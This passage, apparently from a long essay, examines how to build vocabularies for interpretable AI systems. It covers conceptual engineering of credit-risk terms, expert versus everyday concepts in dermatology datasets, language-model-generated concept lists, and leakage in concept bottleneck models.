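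The scores below, from 0 to 3, are invented, and another designer could reasonably give different ones.

| Criterion | Forecast | Affordability |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3: people already use "high risk" for borrowers who may not repay | 2: it misses people who could pay but don't |
| Exactness | 2: two good models might give the same person 17% and 24% | 3: anyone with her statements and a list of what counts as a bill gets the same answer |
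| Fruitfulness | 3: the lender can estimate its losses and set its interest rates | 1: it is a weaker guide to missed payments |
| Simplicity | 1: short to state, but no applicant can apply it | 3: it needs only arithmetic |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

The two definitions have equal totals, so the result depends on the weights. If similarity is only a condition that both meet, and the other three criteria get weights of 3, 2 and 1 in Isaac's order, the forecast definition scores 14 and the other scores 12.

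The fruitfulness scores, however, assume that the lender's questions are the ones that matter. Isaac calls fruitfulness a malleable criterion, which may vary with the aims of the person who applies it. An applicant wants to know what she could change. The affordability definition tells her that repayments of $200 would have been acceptable, while the forecast tells her almost nothing. If her questions set the fruitfulness scores, the forecast gets 1 and affordability 3, and affordability wins by 18 to 8. Neither definition has changed. (The definition that the driver can check also happens to be the one that counts against her, so a concept that is easy to contest need not be a favourable one.)

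The criteria also conflict. A list of forty kinds of bill would make the affordability definition more exact but harder to use. Similarity and fruitfulness conflict more deeply, because "piscis" became useful to biologists by departing from "fish". As a lender's forecasts improve, they may likewise identify people nobody would have thought risky, such as a customer who buys second-hand tools at a pawn shop.

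### Whether a new concept changes the subject

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication, which replaces an everyday concept with an exact scientific one, changes the subject and so doesn't help someone who is puzzled by the everyday concept. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. A loan applicant who asks whether the lender thinks she is a bad risk could make the same complaint if the answer is a sum involving her electricity bill.

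Carnap could reply that he was offering a tool to replace the old concept for some purposes, and never claimed to be describing it. Many conceptual engineers now go further and hold that a concept's function matters more than its identity. Van de Poel (2025) writes in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters* that adapting a concept to a new function may well change the subject, but that on a functional view this does not invalidate the project. Isaac likewise takes the similarity condition to require continuity of function.

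*How Not to Change the Subject* (Haslanger, 2020) defends a more ambitious reply, arguing that the functional role of some social concepts can justify critics in saying that they are improving a concept rather than replacing it. Haslanger concedes that it is somewhat unclear why anyone should insist on this difference.

The functional reply works only if the term still serves the same function, which a designer can check by listing the questions people used the old term to answer. Two such questions are "Why did you refuse me?" and "Do you think I'm dishonest?" Both definitions of "high risk" answer only the first. If applicants commonly read the phrase as an accusation, the lender has changed the subject for them, however its internal documents define the phrase, and it should use a different one.

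### Choosing by purposes or by needs

Haslanger's best-known proposal, from 2000, makes purpose the main test of a concept. She asks whether our concepts are effective tools for our legitimate purposes and, if not, which concepts would serve those purposes better. Her purpose was to fight injustice, so she proposed a concept of "woman" that, roughly, picks out people oppressed on the basis of sex. Critics soon noticed that a queen might not count as a woman under this definition. Van de Poel favours a reading on which this objection misses the point, because Haslanger wanted to jolt people into seeing gender differently and did not expect the dictionary definition to change.

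The proposal explains why the scores for "high risk" depended on who was asking, but it leaves open the hard question of which purposes are "legitimate". An existing purpose may be harmful. For example, a lender could find "irregular employment" highly effective for avoiding customers who take small, unprofitable loans. Veit and Browning (2026), in *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*, separate naturalist projects from moral ones and argue that the two often conflict. The two definitions of "high risk" could conflict in this way if the lender wanted accurate forecasts and a regulator wanted fair access to loans.

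A morally attractive concept may also be impossible to apply. Grote and Huang discuss fairness towards people who belong to several groups at once, such as black Christian women. Suppose an auditor sorts a lender's 12,000 applicants by two sexes, five ethnic groups, six religions and four age bands. That makes 240 groups with an average of 50 people each, and the rarer groups might contain three or four. The auditor can't tell from four people whether the lender treats their group unfairly. Some statistical methods relax the test for small groups, but this lowers the standard for people who are often already marginalised. Grote and Huang describe an alternative that guarantees every group a minimum standard of treatment, though large differences between groups can remain.

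*The Ethics of Conceptualization* (Queloz 2025) argues that people's reasons for using a concept lie in the needs they discover when they step back from it and look at their own situation. Queloz holds that people sometimes need a concept that is vague, superficial or in conflict with another, though philosophers have often assumed that precision and consistency are always virtues. The word "suspicious" on a melanoma leaflet is vague, for instance, but a patient needs a reason to see a doctor before anyone has measured anything, and a precise threshold could persuade her to stay at home.

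The definition of a word such as "creditworthy" can hide a conflict between values. Van de Poel recalls a dispute over liberty between the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Bernard Williams. Dworkin wanted a concept of liberty that would no longer conflict with justice. Williams objected that such a concept would hide a real political disagreement. Similarly, a lender could define "deserves a loan" as "likely to repay", which would rule out by definition any deserving applicant who is likely to default. Keeping the two concepts separate lets people argue about whether some of those applicants deserve a loan anyway.

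A designer who starts from needs can ask applicants and loan officers what goes wrong for them when a term is missing. But the lender needs to avoid losses, and the applicant needs a car to get to work. When their needs call for different concepts, the designer still has to decide whose needs count for more.

### Whether anyone can change a word's meaning

Putnam and Burge argued that surroundings, history and experts settle what a word applies to. If they are right, deciding what a word ought to mean may be pointless. Koch (2018) sets out this argument in three premises in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*.

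1. Externalism is true of many words, including the ones that conceptual engineers typically want to change.
2. If externalism is true of a word, changing its meaning is beyond our control.
3. If we cannot control a word's meaning, conceptual engineering does not apply to it.

In *Fixing Language* (2018), Cappelen accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. He thinks the processes that change meanings are mostly too messy to understand and that no group has much control over them, but that we should still keep trying to improve our concepts. He points out that political philosophers propose theories of justice without a method for bringing justice about.

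Koch finds the comparison unconvincing. A theory of justice can guide people who do not yet know how to put it into practice, but not people who know they never can. He therefore attacks the second premise and begins by distinguishing four kinds of control.

| | Immediate control | Long-range control |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Typing a letter | Losing weight |
| A group | Deciding an election | Reaching a climate target |

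Koch argues that people have collective long-range control over meanings. He relies on theories by Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt, on which a word refers, roughly, to the main causal source of the beliefs its users associate with it. For example, if Mary travels in 1750 to Twin Earth, where the lakes contain XYZ instead of H2O, and calls the liquid in a lake "water", she is wrong, because nearly everything she believes about water comes from H2O. If she stays and spends decades drinking the local liquid and talking about it, most of her beliefs will come from XYZ, and her word will refer to XYZ. The change is gradual, and Devitt allows that a word may refer partly to one thing and partly to another during the transition.

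Settlers who knew the difference could bring about the same change on purpose. Their scientists would describe XYZ as "water", doctors would tell patients to drink more of it, and parents would warn children about it. If enough people kept doing this, the word would come to mean XYZ. Mary could hardly change even her own meaning without others joining in.

This is a good answer to the claim that externalism makes deliberate change impossible, but it is of little help to a design team, which would need millions of speakers to cooperate. Neufeld (2024), in *Engineering Social Concepts*, gives a further reason for caution. She argues from leading psychological theories of concepts that the parts of a concept that produce stereotypes depend on the statistics of people's environment. A lender could define "irregular employment" in neutral terms, but if people with irregular jobs are often short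 of money, readers will keep associating the phrase with unreliability.

Pinder (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning*, thinks externalism hardly matters to conceptual engineering. Externalism mainly concerns what words mean in the language, while conceptual engineers can aim to change what speakers mean by them, which speakers have much more control over.

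### Defining a term for one system

A designer usually needs "high risk" to have a settled meaning only in one lender's system, not in English generally. She can stipulate that meaning, that is, announce how she will use the term. Peet (2023), in *Deciding What We Mean*, explains why this works. He announces that in his paper "fish" will mean creatures with fins that live in water, and then remarks that fish is the only seafood he enjoys. Nobody can fairly report him as saying that he dislikes whale, because whales fit his definition. On Peet's account, a word's meaning on a given occasion is whatever use it is fitting to hold the speaker to, and an announced definition is nearly always a very strong reason to hold the speaker to that use, even if the audience wasn't listening.

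The externalist challenge therefore has little force against a term that a designer defines for one system. On Peet's account, though, a stipulation usually lapses outside its original setting, because people there have no reason to expect the special meaning. Loan officers who have learned the lender's definition of "high risk" will use it at work, but an applicant who receives a letter has never seen that definition and can reasonably hold the lender to the ordinary sense. The letter therefore has to include the definition too.

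Some words also have associations too strong for any definition to remove. In Peet's example, a speaker announces that a racial slur will mean "lazy people who don't pay taxes", then says that such people do not belong in the country. Even if the audience goes along with the definition, he has still said something racist. Milder words may also keep their associations. If a lender defined "dishonest" as "gave two different addresses", a rejected applicant could still fairly complain that the lender had called her dishonest.

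Writing a definition does not change what a detector computes. If Cappelen and Dever are right that training labels anchor a detector's output, the designer has to relabel cases and retrain the detector. Grote and Huang similarly argue that machine learning concepts in general spread only if people can turn them into something measurable. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and published a test for it. His definition spread widely, partly because a million-dollar competition used the test.

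Van de Poel's distinction between specific and generic concepts helps show how much a designer should try to define. A specific concept has a clear function in one practice, while a generic concept has many functions in many practices, though the difference is one of degree. "Control", for example, is generic because people apply it to thermostats, elections and their own lives. For self-driving cars, philosophers have proposed the more specific "meaningful human control", which requires, among other things, that the car respond to a person's reasons. This concept is meant to reduce the danger to others and to show who is responsible, so people can judge it by whether it does both.

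Van de Poel gives four reasons why generic concepts are hard to engineer. They have no single function to serve as a standard, they are entangled with other concepts, designers cannot control their use, and it is unclear who has the authority to change them. On this view, a lender can define "two-year arrears forecast above 20%" but should not try to define "creditworthy".

The history of brain death supports this advice. In the mid-twentieth century, mechanical ventilators began to keep patients' hearts beating after all brain activity had stopped, and doctors did not know whether to treat these patients as alive. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, call this a conceptual gap, a new situation for which people have neither a term nor rules. The concept of brain death filled the gap, which they describe as adaptation because it restored a distinction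 that the ventilator had upset rather than improving the concept of death. Van de Poel thinks the new concept succeeded because the Harvard committee that proposed it kept to comatose patients and organ transplants, and left the general concepts of life and death alone.

Credit vocabularies also need this kind of repair. "No credit file" used to mean that a lender knew almost nothing about an applicant's payment history. Once lenders can read bank transactions, an applicant with no file may have ten years of visible rent payments. The designer could add an entry such as "no loans, but regular rent payments" without first developing a theory of creditworthiness.

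### Experts, affected people and the model

The case for using experts' concepts is strongest when a category has to be accurate. A pathologist can test whether a lesion is malignant and can sometimes prove a colleague wrong. Shared professional categories also let hospitals compare results, which would be impossible if every clinic used its patients' words. Van de Poel adds that professionals who develop a specific concept for their own practice have at least some authority over it, and cites the astronomers' definition of "planet".

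Being good at applying a category does not give anyone the right to decide what the category is for. Until 1973, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Psychiatrists could perhaps have applied that label consistently, but the dispute was about whether homosexuality was a disorder at all, and gay activists were right that it was not. Expert authority is also weaker when experts disagree, as dermatologists do about many criteria.

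The philosopher Miranda Fricker makes the best-known argument for using the concepts of affected people. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where people cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had too little part in shaping the shared vocabulary. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. Wood quit after a professor repeatedly groped her and the stress made her ill. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had to state why she had left. She could not find words for it, so she wrote "personal reasons", and the office rejected her claim. Other women later recognised the experience, and a group of them named it "sexual harassment".

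Wood was in nearly the same position as an applicant limited to a fixed list of concepts. The form had a space for her reason, but her claim still failed because the concept she needed was missing. A designer with good data on past claims might never have noticed the gap, since the records would have listed her reason as "personal reasons".

The best objection is that people's authority over their own experience does not extend to its causes or to everything else they say about it. The woman who saw neat edges on her mole knew how it looked to her, but this did not make it harmless. People in the same situation may also disagree about a word, and an applicant who wants a loan has a stake in how its terms are defined. These are good reasons not to let one applicant's use of "irregular employment" replace the lender's, but weak reasons to leave her experience off the list, because adding an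 entry leaves the others unchanged. Fricker's argument therefore gives affected people a strong claim to add concepts and a weaker one to overrule existing ones.

One reason to use the model's distinctions is their predictive power. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes training as automated conceptual engineering, since a network develops the representations that its task requires. An image classifier can learn to represent fur, car windows and wheels without being told to. If conceptual engineers judge concepts by how well they serve a function, then a distinction that remains after millions of training adjustments has already met a demanding standard.

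That test, however, measures only success at the training task, which the developer chose. A prediction can also change the outcome it is about, and Grote and Huang discuss such "performative predictions". If a model predicts crime in a neighbourhood, the police may send more officers there and record more crimes, which then seem to confirm the prediction. The same can happen in lending. Suppose two people can each afford $350 a month and each borrow $10,000 over three years. The model rates one of them low risk, so she gets an interest rate of 8% and pays about $313 a month. It rates the other high risk, so he gets 24%, owes about $392 a month and falls behind. Both predictions were correct, although both borrowers would have paid at 8%. Good predictions are therefore a reason to investigate a model's concept, but they are a reason to use it only if the decision didn't help to produce the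 outcome.

### Sorting the terms

None of the three parties has the best claim to every term. Sawyer's *Kinds of Kinds* distinguishes natural kinds such as mass, social kinds such as marriage, and traditional philosophical kinds such as truth. Sorting terms by what would settle a dispute about them is more useful for oversight and gives four classes.

Factual terms, such as "malignant", "pigment network" or "three jobs in two years", describe something that people can check. For these terms, the experts' definition has the strongest claim to govern, provided the profession has a test that the other parties accept. Patients and applicants still supply evidence. For example, only the patient may know that a mole bled last week. A model may become better than the experts at recognising cases, but its accuracy is measured against tissue tests, so the pathologists' definition still governs. If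 a model finds a useful distinction that no expert has named, that distinction should get its own entry in the vocabulary.

The law defines terms such as "bankruptcy", so designers have almost no freedom to redefine them. A court order makes someone bankrupt. A detector that infers bankruptcy from spending habits is wrong whenever it labels someone without such an order bankrupt, even if its guesses predict default well. People who think the legal definition is unjust can try to change it through the courts or the legislature, where others can argue against them.

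Even when everyone agrees on the facts, no test can settle whether a borrower is "creditworthy", a debt is "excessive" or a decision is "fair". Lenders are parties to the dispute, so neither they nor a model trained on their decisions can settle it. The people who live with the decisions have the strongest claim to shape these concepts. But they disagree with each other, and other borrowers help to pay for bad loans, so they need a public process, such as a consultation or a regulator's hearing. Van de Poel warns against leaving generic concepts to the government, because a state that decided what "liberty" means for everyone would be authoritarian. A regulator can avoid this by ruling only on a narrow question, such as how much debt is excessive for a car loan. Where possible, the detector should report the facts, and a person should apply the evaluative word and have to defend it.

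Experiential terms, such as "itching", "exhausted" or "afraid to go back to work", describe what something is like for a person. That person's concept has the strongest claim to govern, because she has the best evidence and because, as Wood's case shows, she can lose a decision for lack of a word. She is the authority on whether she itches, but not on why. A doctor may doubt that she is telling the truth, but shouldn't redefine "itching" to require a visible rash.

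Many terms combine several of these classes and are easier to judge in parts. In "irregular employment", the driver's hours are a fact, the lender can stipulate how much they must vary to count as irregular, and it is an evaluative question whether that variation is a good reason to refuse her. The forecast definition of "high risk" combines a factual estimate, which can be tested against later repayments, with an evaluative choice of 20% as the limit. If the forecasts are accurate, about four in five of the borrowers just above the limit would not miss three payments, and the lender cannot tell from its data whether it is right to refuse them.

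## Building the vocabulary from expert categories or everyday words

If a designer decides to use "plaque" as dermatologists do, somebody still has to write down the definition, use it to label thousands of photographs and train a detector on the result. The meaning can shift at each step. It can also shift when the vocabulary consists of everyday words, which developers now mostly get from a language model.

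### Turning a textbook into 48 concepts

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) uses expert categories for skin disease. It provides a public collection of 3,886 photographs with labels for 48 clinical concepts, such as "plaque", "scale" and "yellow".

Two dermatologists, with five and six years of experience, used a popular textbook to help them choose terms for the most common shapes, sizes, colours and textures from the standard set their field uses to describe skin. Both had to approve every term before they reviewed the photographs. This order is sensible, because people who pick terms while looking at the cases may tailor the list to those cases.

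The next step is to define each category. SkinCon's labellers worked without detailed definitions because dermatologists already know the terms. The textbook definitions are precise. A plaque is a raised area more than 1 cm wide but less than 1 cm high, and a nodule is at least 1 cm high. But Daneshjou and colleagues concede that judging size from a photograph is subjective, so even a precise definition can lead to inconsistent labels if labellers can't measure the features it relies on. A lender has no textbook definition of "irregular employment", so it would have to write its own, along with some borderline cases and how to label each.

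One dermatologist then marked which concepts appeared in each photograph. Checking 3,886 photographs for 48 concepts took about 187,000 yes-or-no decisions, and this labour is the main burden of the expert route. Two earlier collections, which covered only signs of melanoma, had 200 and 1,011 photographs.

Other dermatologists checked the labels. One reviewed the existing labels on 323 photographs and agreed with 97.6% of them. This check can reveal wrong labels but not missing ones. Two others labelled 956 photographs independently and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds if it covers all 48 answers per photograph. The photographs in the first check had just over three concepts each, and at that rate someone who ticked nothing would have scored about 93%.

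SkinCon relied on one main labeller, so that person's judgment became the label. A designer with several labellers needs a rule for settling disagreements. A majority vote is quick but turns a two-to-one split into a definite yes. A panel can discuss each disputed case and add its reasons to the definition, but this is slow, and junior members may defer to senior ones. The designer can also store the share of votes, so a border that two of three dermatologists call irregular gets 0.67. The detector then learns to predict the share of dermatologists who would say yes, rather than how irregular the border is.

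Daneshjou and colleagues trained detectors on the internal activity of an existing skin classifier. The detectors' accuracy levelled off at around 50 example photographs per concept, so the researchers used only the 22 concepts that had at least that many in the larger part of the collection, which excluded more than half of the experts' list.

### Where the expert list falls short

Rare concepts can be very important. A "burrow", the track a scabies mite leaves in the skin, is strong evidence of scabies. SkinCon has only five photographs of burrows, compared with more than 2,000 of "erythema", or redness.

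Pooling collections helps only partly. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combines SkinCon with three other sources into 20,411 records that use the same 48 concepts. The source from clinics in South India had no cases of "blue", and a source from sub-Saharan Africa supplied 92% of the cases of "excoriation" (scratch marks). A detector trained on the pool would learn about scratch marks almost entirely from one group of patients, and it might also learn features of their skin or of the local cameras.

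Some distinctions that matter to a decision are missing from the standard. SkinCon's list has no entry for asymmetry or for an irregular border, the first two items on the melanoma checklist. The list was meant to describe skin disease in general, so this isn't a mistake, but a dermatologist who used it to review moles would lack two of the usual reasons for removing one.

Wermelinger and colleagues estimated how much diagnostic information the 48 concepts contain. They gave a classifier the concepts from human labels and captions, so that errors by an image-based detector could not affect the result, and had it choose among nine broad diagnoses. Their main measure is, roughly, how often the classifier ranks a patient with a given diagnosis above one without it. The classifier scored 0.856 with the concepts and 0.891 with features that a general vision network had extracted from the photographs.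 The vocabulary may not account for the whole gap, because for two of the sources a language model had extracted the concepts from captions, and any feature the caption writer had not mentioned counted as absent.

The researchers could also drop 18 of the 48 concepts without a significant loss on this measure, but only eight on another. Shorter lists take less work to label, but the test was coarse because it used nine broad diagnoses, and nearly three quarters of the records had the same one. Some of the concepts that could be dropped may also be the easiest for a reviewer to check.

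A model can also learn bad weights for good concepts. In Daneshjou and colleagues' bottleneck model, "scar" counted as evidence that a lesion was benign. Some skin cancers look like scars, and cancers that return after surgery often appear next to one, but the collection probably contained few such cases. A dermatologist who correctly added "scar" for one of these patients would have pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

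### Getting everyday words from a language model

Many designers have no panel of experts and no budget for labelling. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) showed, with a system called LaBo, that a language model could write the vocabulary instead.

1. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, in response to prompts such as "describe what the axolotl looks like".
2. A second language model splits the sentences into short phrases, and a program deletes the names of the classes.
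3. An algorithm selects about 50 phrases per class. It favours phrases that fit few other classes, and sets of phrases that cover many aspects of the class.
4. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, scores how well each phrase matches each photograph.
5. A linear function computes the class from these scores.

LaBo does not require people to label concepts. With one training photograph per class, it averaged 63% accuracy on 11 image collections, compared with 52% for a classifier that used CLIP's image features directly. With all the training photographs, LaBo scored 85.7% and the direct classifier 87.4%.

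The phrases themselves were less satisfactory. Crowd workers judged the five most heavily weighted phrases for a sample of classes. They marked 4.8% as not visual and 8.0% as nonsensical, and said 10.2% contained words they did not know. They also looked at the ten photographs that CLIP had ranked highest for each phrase, and thought the phrase applied to only 14% of them on average, though some of the photographs were tiny, which made the task harder. One of the top phrases for archery was advice to keep the bow and arrows somewhere safe and dry. For skin lesions, "dark brown or black" was among the top three phrases for both melanoma and ordinary moles, which it describes accurately but does not help tell apart.

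Current models probably write less nonsense than GPT-3, but the method has changed little. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (June 2026), Shi, Yan and colleagues ask a language model for the most important features of each class, the things most commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They discard phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too similar to a class name and near-duplicates of phrases already on the list.

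The question about surroundings is risky because the classifier may learn to recognise an object by what appears near it. For a tench, a freshwater fish, the example answers in the prompt include a net, a rod and bait. If a designer asked what commonly appears around a melanoma in clinical photographs, a correct answer would be "a ruler", which the classifier might then use to identify melanomas.

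Shi and colleagues also tested how much the vocabulary depends on chance. They ran the whole procedure five times for a collection with 100 classes. It produced an average of 26.4 different phrases per class before filtering and 17.5 after. The average overlap between two vocabularies was 0.48, measured as the number of concepts in both divided by the number in either, with close synonyms counted as the same concept. At that level of overlap, if two lists had 100 phrases each, about 65 on each would have a counterpart on the other.

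If a lender generated its list of reasons this way, the list might cover an applicant's circumstances on Monday but not on Tuesday. The lender should at least save one version and reuse it when retraining the model. It could also run the procedure several times and keep only the phrases that recur, but that would favour conventional descriptions over unusual ones.

### Whose words they are

A machine-written list does not represent any particular group of speakers. Texts that contain the word "melanoma" probably come mostly from doctors, health services and journalists, so a model prompted with that word will tend to write like a health leaflet. The man who saw "a black fly squashed on a mirror" did not yet know he had a melanoma. Prompting with the diagnosis favours descriptions by people who already know it, but patients need words to use before the diagnosis. Interviews like those of Walter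 and colleagues are a better source for these words. Varying the prompt is a poor substitute, because Murthy and colleagues could reproduce little of the variety in human concepts with simulated people.

Matching the words to images also introduces the way caption writers use them, and caption writers may apply "irregular" differently from both leaflet writers and the patients who read the list.

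Shi and colleagues used an object detector for this step. It searched each training photograph only for the concepts on its class's list, and the researchers treated all other concepts as absent during training. In a human check of 453 image-concept pairs, 91% of the concepts the detector had found were present. But so were 73% of the concepts outside the class's list that the trained network had rated highly, so the training labels had in effect marked many visible things as absent. The researchers recommend treating unchecked concepts as unknown, which lowered their accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

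The object detector was also poor at recognizing relations. The researchers tested it on pairs of descriptions, such as a dog jumping for a frisbee and a dog resting beside one, and it accepted 97% of the false ones. GPT-4o, a general model that takes images and text, accepted 19%. A vocabulary built with such a detector will work better for things than for what is happening to them, so "crust" is a safer entry than "crust that keeps coming back".

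A language model's list is therefore best used as a first draft. A designer can show it to patients or applicants, ask them to apply each phrase to their own case, and remove the phrases they can't use. For any phrase that will influence decisions, people should then label a sample of cases, as in the expert route.

### How the answer leaks through the concepts

Leakage can occur even when a detector gives the right answer for every concept, wherever the list of concepts comes from. Most detectors output a score rather than a yes or no, and the exact score can carry information about the final answer that the true concept does not contain.

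Suppose a skin classifier has two concepts, "irregular border" and "atypical network". In the training photographs, melanomas usually have a ruler next to them. Some benign moles also have both an irregular border and an atypical network, so the two concepts alone can't separate them from the melanomas. If the developer trains the detector and the decision stage together, the detector can learn to score the border slightly higher when there is a ruler and the network slightly higher when there isn't. The decision stage then computes, say, 10 × border − 10 × network, and the logistic formula turns the result into a probability of melanoma.

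| Case | Border | Network | Result | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, with a ruler | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 | 95% |
| Benign mole, without a ruler | 0.6 | 0.9 | −3 | 5% |
| The same melanoma, after a dermatologist confirms the network | 0.9 | 1.0 | −1 | 27% |
| Either lesion, with the scores rounded | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Both signs are present in both lesions and every score is above 0.5, so the concepts are 100% accurate. But the decision stage can still detect whether there is a ruler from the difference between the scores. When the dermatologist confirms a sign of melanoma, she overwrites its score, which changes that difference, and the classifier predicts a benign mole. In this small example, the negative weight on "atypical network" would make an auditor suspicious, but with dozens of concepts, the same information can be spread across many scores, with only a little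 in each.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for concept bottleneck models, measure the leakage of a concept as

max(0, (I(c; y) − I(c*; y)) / H(y)),

where c is the predicted value, c* the true value and y the correct final answer. I and H stand for mutual information and uncertainty, as in Barker and colleagues' method for choosing bird concepts. Suppose half of the lesions are melanomas and all of them show both signs. The true concept values then reveal nothing about the diagnosis, but either score alone reveals it completely, so each concept has a leakage of 1, the maximum.

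This measure is calculated for one concept at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when concepts are combined. If each melanoma had two equal scores, either both 0.9 or both 0.6, and each benign mole had one score of 0.9 and one of 0.6, neither score alone would reveal anything about the diagnosis. The measured leakage would be 0, even though the two scores together would determine the diagnosis.

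Alshami and colleagues found a real case in PartImageNet, a collection of photographs of animals and objects. It has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all parts such as "quadruped head" or "car side mirror". Knowing that an animal has a head, a body, feet and a tail does not reveal which four-legged animal it is, and a classifier given the true concepts got only about 12% of the photographs right. Yet a standard concept bottleneck model, whose concept values were 99% accurate, got 71% right. The presence or absence of the parts cannot explain this result, so most of the model's success must have come from extra information in the concept scores.

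### Remedies and what they cost

A developer can round the scores so the decision stage receives only a yes or no for each concept. In the tests by Alshami and colleagues, models with such "hard" concepts had almost no leakage. On PartImageNet their accuracy fell to 9% or 10%. On the bird photographs, where the attributes describe the species fairly well, they got 72% or 73% right, about the same as the models with scores. Rounding therefore lowers accuracy only slightly if the vocabulary is sufficient for the task, and a large drop is a sign that concepts are missing. Rounding also hides doubt, because 0.51 and 0.99 both become a yes. The reviewer's screen can still show the original score, as long as the decision stage doesn't use it.

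Training can reduce leakage without rounding. When Alshami and colleagues gave the concept labels more weight in training, leakage on PartImageNet fell steadily, though the models with scores still had some leakage.

If leakage occurs because the vocabulary is too small, the designer can add the missing concepts, but this requires more labelling. Sinha and Zhang describe designs that need less labelling because they add either unlabelled concepts or a side channel that carries information from the image straight to the decision. The model can then stay accurate while relying less on extra information hidden in the named concepts. But part of the decision now depends on something that nobody can name or correct. If the side channel were the main cause of a loan refusal, a US lender could not state the specific reason.

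Too many concepts can also defeat the purpose. Shi and colleagues point out that with enough concepts, a linear classifier can be accurate even if the concept values are random combinations of the image features. They therefore let only the five strongest concepts count towards each match between an image and a class. Their model got 81.9% right on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, compared with 83.9% for a classifier without concepts. The gap was wider on bird images, where their model got 75.0% right and the classifier without concepts got 84.5%.

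### Checking a detector against its name

The PartImageNet result shows that accuracy on the concept labels is not enough. A more demanding test is to change the concept in the picture and see whether the detector's output changes. Alshami and colleagues tested detectors trained on the bird collection using images edited to replace one attribute with another. The detectors recognised the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of the images, which is worse than chance. A likely reason is that the collection gives every bird of a species the same attributes, even if a branch hides the relevant part. A detector can therefore score well by recognising the species and reporting its usual attributes.

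Heat maps can show whether a detector responds to the right part of an image. On PartImageNet, only 11% to 23% of the highlighted evidence lay on the part the concept named, depending on the model and the type of heat map. Low shares are partly expected, since a car's side mirror typically fills less than 1% of the picture. Sinha and Zhang report a clearer failure, in which the models still gave a value for the concept after researchers completely masked the relevant part.

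A detector may also respond to several unrelated things, as when one called "crane" reacts to both the bird and the machine. This is a particular problem when a system finds its own concepts and people or programs name them afterwards. Alshami and colleagues tested two automatic checks for this problem. Their own check takes the 15 images that a detector responds to most strongly, uses a vision network to convert the highlighted regions into lists of numbers, and tests whether these lists fall into separate clusters. An older check has a vision-language model describe the regions and measures how varied the descriptions are.

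Forty-five participants judged 60 concepts, each from five highlighted image regions, to test which check is closer to human judgement. They agreed with each other fairly well (0.70 on a scale similar to kappa). Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the clustering check and 0.18 with the descriptions. Clustering is therefore good enough to pick out suspicious concepts for a person to examine, but not to approve a vocabulary without human review. The participants could miss a second meaning if it did not appear in the five regions. On a collection of everyday photographs, the clustering check classed between 33% and 65% of the concepts in five systems as mixed, though a stricter threshold would have given lower figures.

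Shi and colleagues checked names more directly. For each of 60 bird concepts, they gave GPT-4o the concept's name, a set of images that scored highly for it and a random set of images. GPT-4o picked out the high-scoring set 77% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Designers could run the same test with the people who will use the vocabulary. If dermatologists can't tell from the name which photographs score highly, they are unlikely to know when to correct the score.

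All of these checks come after training. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) instead build the evidence into the model. Their system usually cuts an image into parts and matches each part to the most similar of a limited set of prototypes, which are pieces of training images. Each prototype has a list of concepts, which the system assigns to any part that matches it. Each concept therefore has an explicit definition, so that a part counts as "blue", for example, if its closest match is prototype 4 or 9. A person can go through the table of prototypes and delete or relabel any that look wrong. In a skin classifier, they could easily spot a picture of a ruler in the row for "irregular border".

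The system uses yes-or-no concepts to prevent leakage. Its concepts were about 90% accurate on the bird photographs, as accurate as those of a standard bottleneck model. On photographs of faces they were less accurate, at 78.5% compared with 81.3%. The researchers also trained it on pictures of digits with deliberately wrong labels. Removing the bad prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

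These results show how much a repair helps after someone finds the bad prototypes, but not how reliably people would find them. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives people more pictures to check. The pictures can also be ambiguous. If the prototype for "irregular border" is a dark mole with a ragged edge, a dermatologist can't tell whether the model matches new moles to it by edge or by colour. Several prototypes for the same concept can make this clearer. In the faces experiment, the prototypes for "brown hair" had different hairstyles, which suggests that style did not matter. For "irregular border", a designer would want the table to include pale moles with ragged edges, and dark moles with smooth edges in rows without that label.

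## Adopting and teaching the model's own concepts

The remaining source of vocabulary is the model itself. In an earlier example, the lender's network had a feature that responded to small purchases just before payday. If that feature predicts missed payments better than anything on the lender's list, the lender has a reason to add it. Loan officers would then need a name for it and a way to learn what it covers.

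### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words are inadequate for understanding and controlling AI. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, from small details to broad categories. If so, understanding and controlling a machine is a communication problem, and both people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised top players in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The program may have recognised a general pattern on the board, but nobody has yet worked out what it was.

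A new word also needs a useful level of detail. The complete arithmetic of a network describes it exactly but is too detailed for anyone to reason with. The statement that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position may be true, but it is too vague to help anyone predict or trust the system's moves. Hewitt and colleagues point out that words such as "doomscroll" and "vibe" survived because people found many occasions to use them. They add that a new concept must be just within the learner's reach.

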